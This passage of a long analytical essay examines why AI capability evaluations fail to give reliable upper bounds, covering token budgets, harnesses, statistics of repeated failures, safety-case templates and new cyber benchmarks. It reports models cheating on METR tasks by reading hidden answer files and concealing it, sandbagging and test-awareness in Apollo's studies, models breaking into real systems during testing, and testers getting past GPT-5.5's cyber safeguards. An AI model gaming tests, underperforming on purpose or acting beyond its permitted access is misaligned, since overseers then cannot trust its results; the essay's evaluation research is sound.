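| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving the attempts out gave METR no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

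Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR's usual method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. That may be too low, because the method counts cheating attempts as failures. This stops cheating from inflating the score, but it can also push the score below what the model is capable of. When a model takes the answer from a hidden file, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task itself. The 11.3-hour figure fairly describes what Sol achieved without cheating, but it is a poor basis for an upper bound. Counting the attempts as successes would be more cautious, but the result is so far beyond METR's longest tasks that it doesn't provide a useful upper bound either.

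METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks also affect how often models cheat. If so, clearer instructions might lead to more honest attempts and narrow the range. How to treat cheating also depends on what the test is for. Breaking into the scoring system is weak evidence about whether a model can write a long program, but it is some evidence of hacking skill, so a tester worried about cyberattacks shouldn't simply discard it.

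METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. METR therefore inferred an upper bound for Sol from the capabilities of other models, using some evidence supplied by Sol's own developer. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

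### Too small a budget

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each attempt, because tokens cost money. If an attempt is cut off at the cap, it counts as a failure, even if the model was one step from the answer.

AISI's tests show how much a token cap can lower a score. When AISI raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the higher limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. In AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed as many as 50 million.

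In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at AISI, looked for the same effect beyond hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added existing results from two cyber benchmarks. They allowed between 10 and 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, they raised the budget from about 64,000 tokens to 5 million. When an attempt grew too long for the model to handle at once, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on, a technique called compaction. The model could also submit up to 999 answers.

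Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (hard mathematics) and TerminalBench (programming) kept rising well past the usual budgets. According to The Decoder, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was around 22%. Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a fixed cap can hide more of a model's ability with each generation. A developer who uses a capped test to show that a new model is no stronger than an old one may get that result only because of the cap.

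A generous protocol can also make a score too high. In one version of the experiment, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct, and could keep trying until it was. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because a model with 999 tries could have solved them by elimination, but the feedback still helped on that benchmark and on SWE-bench Pro. Such feedback is more realistic for cyberattacks, where the attacker can usually see at once whether an attack worked, than for planning a biological weapon, where the planner can't immediately find out whether each idea is right.

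Allowing more attempts can raise a score even when the budget for each attempt is fixed. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests before the release of GPT-5.5, the model solved 66.7% of the expert-level hacking tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% in at least one of five attempts. The single-attempt score therefore understates what an attacker who can retry could do. If every attempt at every task had carried a one-in-three chance of failure, five independent attempts would have left fewer than 1% of the tasks unsolved. The actual figure was 9.5%, which suggests that a few tasks were beyond the model under those conditions. Failures that persist across repeated attempts are much better evidence for an upper bound than failures on a single attempt.

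OpenAI used a test of AI research ability, along with three other tests, to rule out High capability in self-improvement. The test has 20 problems that each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day, and models get one attempt at diagnosing each. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, the best of the three models compared scored 5.8%, or little more than one problem. Any leaked answers would have raised this score, so they don't undermine its use as an upper bound. However, it's unclear how many more problems a model would diagnose with several attempts, more tokens or a better harness. The older GPT-5.3-Codex got the top score, ahead of GPT-5.5, but with so few successes that could be chance.

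Limited time and access also make a dangerous ability easier to miss. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement, but some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model when they used to get weeks. Researchers also often share a connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

### When does a score stop being a lower bound?

OpenAI's playbook asks outside testers to state whether their result supports a claim about what a model can do under strong elicitation, how it compares with other models under equal conditions, or how well its safeguards withstand attack. For claims about ability, OpenAI wants testers to use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. It calls avoidable weakness in the setup "a measurement failure".

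If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI advises testers to describe it as performance under that harness and budget, not as a ceiling. If it is still rising after they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible, OpenAI says they should make clear that it is "only a lower-bound estimate". OpenAI also recommends giving the expected cost of each success where possible. At $50 an attempt, even a model that succeeds only once in 20 attempts would give an attacker a success for about $1,000.

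OpenAI's advice about when a score isn't a ceiling is sensible, but it gives no rule for when a score is one. If performance generally levels off as budgets grow, testers could raise the budget until the score stops improving and set the bound there. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found that gains diminish with larger budgets and that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period it examined.

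McFadyen and colleagues explain why a flat curve may be misleading. The model may have reached a limit on the number of turns, run out of time, or lost track of its earlier work because the harness handled long records badly. They also kept their own methods simple so that their results would show the least that basic techniques can achieve. A plateau is therefore evidence about a model in a particular harness, and the curve might rise again in a different one.

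### The wrong harness

In an extreme example from September, GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and it scores models on how efficiently they use their moves compared with people.

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long games. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with effort set to "none" (35.2%)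 than at low effort (17.5%), so testers can't assume that a more generous setting will bring out more ability.

OpenAI had found the same weakness with an earlier model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later measured a gain from the same two changes with Astra.

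ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness: it lets them compare all companies' models under the same conditions. But comparisons are misleading when they mix scores from different harnesses. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

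ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous capability. If it did, a developer with only the Standard result could have cited a 37-point gap as evidence of a limit, even though two software changes would have removed nearly all of it. The higher score may partly reflect the better harness rather than the model's own intelligence, but an upper bound should still account for it, because a person misusing the model could use that harness too. The same problem arose in Anthropic's code-speeding test, which does concern safety, when an experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's result.

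Sometimes a model fails because of an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April after getting stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, and AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes a milder case, in which Kapoor's team had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. An automated benchmark might well have recorded that run as a failure.

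### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons gets no points for it, even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore gave AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses less often. The Center's experts used it whenever the ordinary version refused a request.

A low score caused by refusals is evidence about a model's safeguards, and doesn't limit what the model could do if someone got around them. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

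Testing for maximum ability led to real breaches in July 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in outside evaluations had also acted against real systems. AISI stopped the evaluations involved, and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, paused its own.

### Deliberate underperformance

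Unlike the other errors that make a score too low, sandbagging can depend on the consequences of the test. A small token budget lowers scores on harmless and dangerous tasks alike, but a sandbagging model might do well on ordinary tests and badly on those that could lead to restrictions, which are the tests used to set an upper bound.

A developer could cause a similar problem by adjusting a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the relevant ability. METR (2024) noted that outside testers may worry about this, and thought active elicitation by the testers would make it harder to get away with.

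Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly. In its tests of GPT-5.5, the model learned that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag. It answered every question correctly in two of the tests and scored 99.6% in a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the earlier GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities.

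However, the model often seemed to recognise that the third test was about its alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developer intended. Its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of this in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of the matching samples without the incentive. In some samples, it explicitly called the exercise a sandbagging or deception evaluation.

GPT-5.5 may not sandbag, whether or not it recognises the test. Or it may have answered honestly because it recognised a test of honesty, and might behave differently in a test that looked like something else. The results give some support to the first explanation. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of recognition, the model still answered more than 99% of those correctly. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so it may have been aware of the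 test in some of those samples too.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of Apollo, describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. Good conduct in a test the model recognises may therefore not carry over to one it doesn't, so a test that finds no sandbagging is weaker evidence that the model tried its best on the tests for dangerous abilities. The experiments measured misbehaviour, not ability, so they don't show that recognising a test lowers a model's score.

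The share of samples with such remarks is hard to interpret. Across all Apollo's tests, it rose from 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3% for one of GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. Forkast, a trade publication, reports a later fall to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. A real fall could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests, or only that it mentioned them less often.

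The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, including by sandbagging (Apollo Research, 2026). It also requires safety margins that allow for the limits of the assessment, but nobody has a reliable way to work out how large the margin for sandbagging should be.

METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, and had shared the incidents, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer such signs, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think a conventional pre-release test can settle whether a model has done so, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

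## What must an evaluation show to support a ceiling?

Even after a developer has removed every error it can find from a low score, the score describes only the results of one set of tests, whereas a ceiling is a claim about what will happen when other people use the model. A defensible claim therefore specifies the system, its harness, budget and any further training, the kind of actor using it, the task, the failure rate, and the date until which the claim holds.

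A full claim about hacking might read: "Until 31 December, a data analyst with no security experience has less than a 1% chance per attempt of breaking into a water company's control system using version 3 of this model, the best harness on sale in June and $1,000 of computing, without further training of the model." The short version, "this model cannot hack a water company", is less clumsy but much easier to refute, because a better harness, a bigger budget, a more skilled user or better tools released later could prove it wrong.

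### A task the harm depends on

Evaluators can't have a model attack a real water company, so the evidence has to come from a proxy task. *Declare and Justify*, by the MIRI researchers Barnett and Thiergart (2024), requires that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If every attack on the water company starts with finding a flaw in its software, a model that can't find flaws can't carry out an attack. A test of writing attack code from scratch doesn't meet this requirement, because an attacker could adapt published code instead, and a model that fails the test may still be good at adapting.

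A proxy that is merely easier than the dangerous task can also support a ceiling, as long as both require the same skill. If a model can't get into a small practice network with no defenders, it probably can't get into a guarded one. This inference is weaker because models' abilities are uneven. The developer should at least check that no earlier model has managed the harder task while failing the easier one.

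The model also has to fail tasks that are no harder than the dangerous one. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), Chan wrote that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but "maybe a dozen or so" of the tasks in METR's suite. Failures on those dozen tasks can support a ceiling only for harms that are at least as difficult, so they don't show that a model is incapable of a dangerous task about as hard as the ones it already solves.

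Even a necessary step may be necessary for only one route to the harm. An attacker who can't find a flaw in the water company's software might instead get a password by sending an employee a convincing email. A developer that tested only flaw-finding would have a ceiling on that kind of attack but not on the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to cover every route that human attackers would find, if they work with experts who know the field as well as the attackers do. They think it is much harder to cover every route open to a model acting on its own, which might find some that people don't.

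*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance. Only 34% explicitly stated their blind spots. Many of these benchmarks measure things like bias or harmful language, so the figures are at best a rough guide to tests of dangerous abilities.

### Testers who try as hard as the attacker

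A model's failures in testing show a limit on what an attacker could do with it only if the testers got at least as much out of the model as the attacker could. How much effort that takes depends on the attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper from GovAI and AISI, describes a novice with up to $1,000 and several weeks for an operation, a moderately resourced state with $1 million to $10 million and several months, and a well-resourced state with up to $1 billion and years. A tester who spends $50,000 and two months has put in comfortably more than the novice could, but only a small fraction of what the well-resourced state could. The same failures can therefore support a ceiling for the novice but not for that state.

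For the strongest attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to use a separate set of practice tasks to keep improving the prompts, the harness and the model's further training until they see no more accidental failures and extra effort brings little improvement.

A ceiling based on a weak attempt to draw out a model's capabilities can be far too low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let data spill past the memory set aside for it) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new harness, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt, about 14 times as many, and 100% with several attempts.

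Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the ability to train it further on examples of the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A ceiling that relies on them therefore also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure.

Even testers who match today's attackers can't use a harness that nobody has built yet, so the score has to be below the dangerous level by more than later tools and prompts are likely to add. Suppose the danger starts at 40% and the model scores 5%, which leaves room for an eightfold improvement. That margin would have covered the roughly twofold gain that Anthropic got from an experimental harness on its task of speeding up code, but not the gain from Project Naptime. Past gains like these are the best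 available guide to how large the margin should be.

Better tools gradually shrink the margin, so the claim needs an expiry date. Without one, people may keep citing a spring result after a harness released in the autumn has made it obsolete. A new version of the model should end the claim early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, similarly recommends continuous verification that updates as systems change.

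An expiry date offers little protection if anyone can download the model's weights. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. Its developer would need a margin large enough to cover every improvement people make while copies are in use.

### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at a hacking task and fails every time. Its true chance of success per attempt, p, may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence can reject any value of p that would make the observed run of failures less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

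p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 attempts, this upper limit is about 9.5%. An attacker who has a 9.5% chance each time and makes ten attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.905^10 is about 0.63. Thirty failures out of 30 therefore don't rule out a model that would usually succeed within ten attempts. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of attempts:

| Tester's attempts, all failures | Upper limit per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts, at that limit | Chance of a success in 100 attempts, at that limit |
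|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |

An attacker who tries as often as the tester did could have up to a 95% chance of success. To show that the chance of success over ten attempts is below 5%, a tester would need 585 failures in a row, or about 58 for every attempt the attacker can make. Supporting the 1% limit in the water company claim would take 299 failures in a row.

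Published results often omit this uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. A reader who sees only "0% solved" can't tell whether the model made ten attempts or a thousand.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true. A model that misreads a task once will often misread it again, so its tenth failure adds little evidence beyond the first, as with the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. Tasks can also resemble one another if one person wrote them all from a template or they all depend on the same trick.

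*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey research. The tester divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are. A ρ of 0 means the results in a group are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means they are always the same.

Suppose the 30 attempts were ten tries at each of three tasks. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and the 30 attempts are equivalent to about 5.5 independent ones. Using this smaller number of attempts in the formula raises the upper limit from 9.5% to about 42%, though Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate. If ρ is 1, the tester effectively has three independent observations, and the limit is 63%.

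The attacker's attempts may not be independent either. If a model can always break into 9.5% of companies and never into the rest, ten attempts on one company have the same 9.5% chance of success as a single attempt. One attempt on each of ten companies has a 63% chance of at least one success. A ceiling should therefore state whether the attacker can switch targets.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. When an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and adjusts each one based on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole exchange as one trial. A second trial starts over with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

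Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude models shows how a rate per prompt can be confused with a rate per answer. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts. Claude 2 gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the prompts, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can therefore calculate only a rate per prompt, although users receive individual answers.

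More attempts don't help if the testers' method could never have worked. Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose the procedure finds the ability in 90% of runs on a capable model, and wrongly seems to find it in 10% of runs on an incapable one. A run that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with an incapable model as with a capable one. If the second rate were 85%, five runs that found nothing would together be weaker evidence than that single run. Kaur says that developers routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the ability in them. The control can mislead if the reference model performs to its full ability and the model under test does not.

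The evidence needed depends on the stakes and on how rare the harm is. Kaur considers a regulator who is undecided between two possible rates of harmful answers and who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 915 trials without a harmful answer are enough to justify release. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites she reviewed has 2,100 questions. She concludes that ordinary benchmarks can give useful reassurance about common harms, but that developers need other evidence for very rare ones.

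Kaur assumed these harm rates for the calculation rather than measuring them. Her conclusion about rare harms also applies less directly to tests of ability, because a tester can set the dangerous task and look for the prompts most likely to succeed. But success rates as low as one in 10,000 could matter for automated hacking, where an attacker may be able to make that many attempts.

### The inability argument, step by step

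*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from 2024, sketches an inability argument as a list of red lines with evidence that the model crosses none of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also cautions that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound. Goemans and colleagues work the idea out in more detail for hacking. They break one large claim into smaller ones until testers can check each of them, and they list "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. Their template has four parts:

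1. **Objective.** The developer claims that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into known and novel kinds. It can't test for novel attacks in advance, so it has to show that it would notice them, revise the safety case and take the model offline quickly if necessary.
2. **Risk models.** For known attacks, the developer combines an actor, a method and a target. In the paper's example, the model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years' experience. The developer needs to test only the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones.
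3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Ideally, it sets the danger thresholds by measuring how well real non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search to help them.
4. **Evaluation.** The developer shows that the model doesn't lift a non-expert to the apprentice's level on either set. It also has to show that the testers tried hard enough and that the model wasn't sandbagging, and independent reviewers check the records.

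Saturation makes the evaluation step itself fail. Once the model scores above the apprentice threshold, the developer can no longer claim that the model is below that threshold, however good the risk models and proxy tasks are.

The argument weakens well before that point. Goemans and colleagues worry that attackers may have better techniques than the testers know about, and that states may have private data to train the model on. They therefore propose a conservative threshold, so that an attacker who gets more out of the model than the testers did still can't do serious harm. If the threshold is 50%, a score of 10% leaves a wide margin for this, but a score of 48% leaves almost none. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* accordingly advises less confidence in the argument as results approach the threshold.

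Once a model passes the threshold, the developer also can no longer test only the easiest risk scenarios. That was enough before because a model that failed at those would probably fail at everything harder. The developer now has to test harder scenarios separately, with suitable tasks and human scores for each level of skill. It also has to explain why helping a non-expert reach the apprentice's level is acceptable, when its original safety case treated that as the danger.

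Testers may have an incentive to pick proxy tasks that the model does badly, which Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater. A developer replacing a saturated test already knows a good deal about where its model fails, so it could easily choose such tasks, even unintentionally. Having outsiders review the choice would help.

Developers that move on to arguments from safeguards will still need some ceilings. For example, the AI Security Institute says that a safety case relying on safeguards against misuse would also have to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

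### Can failures limit ability at all?

In their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, Barnett and Thiergart, like Apollo Research, conclude that testing can't establish upper bounds because testers can't know whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. They add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from examples in its prompt.

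Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. To assess that risk, testers need to find only what human attackers could find, not everything the model could do. They reject the claim that nobody could ever get a model to do something, but accept that testers could in principle show that a particular kind of attacker can't. They think it "extremely likely" that the tests of 2024 missed important threats or failed to bring out all that the models could do.

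The Project Naptime result supports that judgement about practice, because the original testers missed most of what the model could do. But it doesn't show that testers who search much harder will keep missing gains of that size. The possibility that a model will learn from its prompt is mainly a reason to require a wide margin, because a model that fails every part of a task badly has much more to learn than one that narrowly fails.

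This argument is strongest for harm that a model might cause of its own accord. Testers then have to match the skill of the model itself, which might use abilities that no human prompt has brought out. Training the model on examples can reveal a known skill that it hides, but testers have no examples of attacks that nobody has invented. A ceiling on what a model could do by itself therefore requires the extra assumption that the model showed its full ability in the tests.

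Kaur holds that an evaluation that finds no harmful output establishes an upper bound. This seems to conflict with Barnett and Thiergart, but her bound applies only to the conditions tested. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, for example, the rate of harmful answers under those conditions is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. She thinks even a very long run without a harmful output is almost no evidence about whether some other procedure could produce one, because even a capable model would rarely succeed.

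That claim is too strong, by her own arithmetic. A model that succeeds on average once in every 1,000 independent attempts would fail 10,000 times in a row in only about one of every 22,000 such runs, so that many failures would be strong evidence against that level of ability. Extra attempts are useless only if the procedure has no chance of working, and a positive control can help detect that.

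Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, list "bounded catastrophic capability" and the absence of hidden objectives among the properties that behavioural tests can't verify. They reason that a model that hides something during a test leaves the same record as one with nothing to hide. But they also consider behavioural tests often adequate for "narrow capability bounds". Their table of claim types doesn't resolve this tension, because it has no entry for the absence of a capability. In it, they rate behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a capability is present and insufficient to show that a hidden objective or deception is absent.

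The two positions are compatible if "narrow" means one skill and one kind of actor. A test can cover the ways a data analyst might use a model to find flaws in software, but not every way a model might contribute to a catastrophe. The argument about hiding also applies less to abilities than to objectives. A hidden objective may not affect behaviour until some later occasion, so testers may have nothing to observe. Testers can usually observe an ability if they set the right task and elicit it well, unless the model is sandbagging.

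Seth and Sankarapu want to add evidence from inside the model. One method uses linear probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of a particular concept in a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, such probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the method worked as well during capability tests, it could help show that a model wasn't sandbagging. But their proposed pilot checks whether a model reliably behaves in a certain way, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon. A model that reliably refuses may still be able to help, so a successful result would support a claim about safeguards rather than a ceiling on capabilities.

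### Two claims about a crossword

Suppose a puzzle magazine offers a prize for completing its monthly cryptic crossword, and the editors want to know whether someone could use a certain AI model to win it. They claim: "Until 30 June, an entrant who can't solve cryptic clues and spends up to $50 on version 3 of this model, in any harness now on sale, has less than a 5% chance of completing the crossword in ten attempts."

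To test it, the editors collect 600 unpublished crosswords, each written by a different reader and no harder than the monthly one. They ask the model to fill in only the top-left quarter of each. Nobody can complete a crossword without filling in that quarter, so the proxy is necessary and easier than the full task. The model tries each crossword once and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, this limits its chance of success to 0.5% per attempt and 4.9% over ten attempts.

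The editors spend $500 on each crossword, try every harness on sale and train a copy of the model on old clues, which entrants can't do. As a positive control, they run a specialised crossword program in the best of the harnesses, and it fills in the quarter 560 times out of 600. Then they look for other ways to win. The magazine's website shows entrants whether each letter is correct, so a model could complete the grid by guessing, without understanding the clues, and the editors switch that feature off. The model's best attempt got three of the quarter's eight answers, which leaves some margin for better tools. The editors will repeat the test if the developer changes the model before June.

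A rival magazine announces that the same model "can't solve cryptic crosswords" because it failed all 30 attempts. Every attempt was at the same crossword, which was much harder than the magazine's prize puzzle. The editors typed the clues into an ordinary chat window, with no tool for checking the number of letters, and their website still confirms correct guesses. They didn't specify a user, a budget or a date in their announcement. The model may well be unable to win their prize, but 30 failures at a much harder puzzle are almost no evidence of that.

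## Can harder tests, or better use of old ones, restore the bound?

A new test can restore an upper bound only if models fail tasks that are no harder than the dangerous task, and the developer learns of those failures before deciding whether to release the model. METR's November 2026 suite partly achieved this for software work, because the best models failed some of its longer tasks. Other researchers have tried attacks on real devices, unsolved mathematics, contests with no maximum score and long practical jobs. Some have instead tried to learn more from tests that models already pass.

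### Attacking real systems

In late June 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, announced a benchmark made of real phones, routers, databases and online services. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that nobody plants a security hole for the model or tells it where to look. Each challenge has an environment (the system under attack, with its ordinary defences), an objective (such as reading a phone's messages) and a configuration (the model's starting position, tools, information and budget). The model proves its success by retrieving a secret string that only a real break-in would reveal.

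In one challenge, the model can reach a phone only by sending it a text message, and one model tried to activate the phone's voice assistant through the message. In another, a model combined several security holes to access private information. Irregular says its first runs found previously unknown security holes in several real systems, and that it is reporting the holes to the vendors.

FrontierCyber's tasks are very close to the harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns finding unknown holes and turning them into attacks on well-defended targets, and a model that does well on FrontierCyber is doing much the same thing. But failures are harder to interpret than on tests with planted holes. Someone who plants a hole knows how hard it is to find, and Irregular acknowledges that this knowledge bounds a model's capability "from both above and below". That knowledge isn't available for FrontierCyber's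 tasks. If a model can't break into a phone, the phone may be too hard for that model, or it may have no hole that anyone could use from that starting position.

Irregular tries to make up for this by estimating each challenge's difficulty in advance. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite based on factors such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code and how strong the defences are. After the runs, it checks its estimates against the models' results. This should work well for ranking models. But if "Elite" partly means "models rarely solve it", a model's failure at Elite challenges doesn't show how it compares with a criminal gang. To show that, Irregular would need to know how human attackers of different skill levels do on the same challenges.

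The benchmark also records partial progress. This helps set an upper bound because an ordinary test gives a near miss and a hopeless attempt the same score of zero. For example, Irregular installs an app with an unusual name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions. A developer that saw this would know that its margin was smaller than the score suggested.

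Results go out of date quickly because a vulnerability that was unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, so a developer can't reuse an older model's failures as a reference point. Irregular published no scores with the announcement and promised a fuller report later.

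### What testers can afford

Another way to get hard cyber tasks is to buy them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about each one for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty of them, the number of tasks in Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million.

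Buying security holes would solve FrontierCyber's main problem, since the tester would know that each one existed and could be exploited. But each would lose much of its value once someone published or patched it. One AI developer told Canal not to worry, because its model could find new holes on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but running the test would then mean attempting the harm it was meant to assess.

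Hard tests are also expensive to run. Testers told Axios that accurate security benchmarks were becoming unaffordable because larger tests need so much computing. They also complained of short access periods and shared connections, which make the problem worse. Chan attributed both to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side".

A small computing budget also makes a failure less informative. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its two simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau.

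The headroom this money buys may not last. Irregular spent six months on FrontierCyber. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through further training and human expertise. Slater has a commercial interest in this claim, but attackers could use the same methods. Private tests can lose their headroom too. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models can now solve some private challenges that had been impossible under the company's testing limits.

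### Problems nobody has solved

Mathematicians have many problems that no one has solved yet. Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of 1,217 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 652 of them were open in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that he thought especially difficult and interesting, and Epoch AI made them into a benchmark. Anyone who solved one could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

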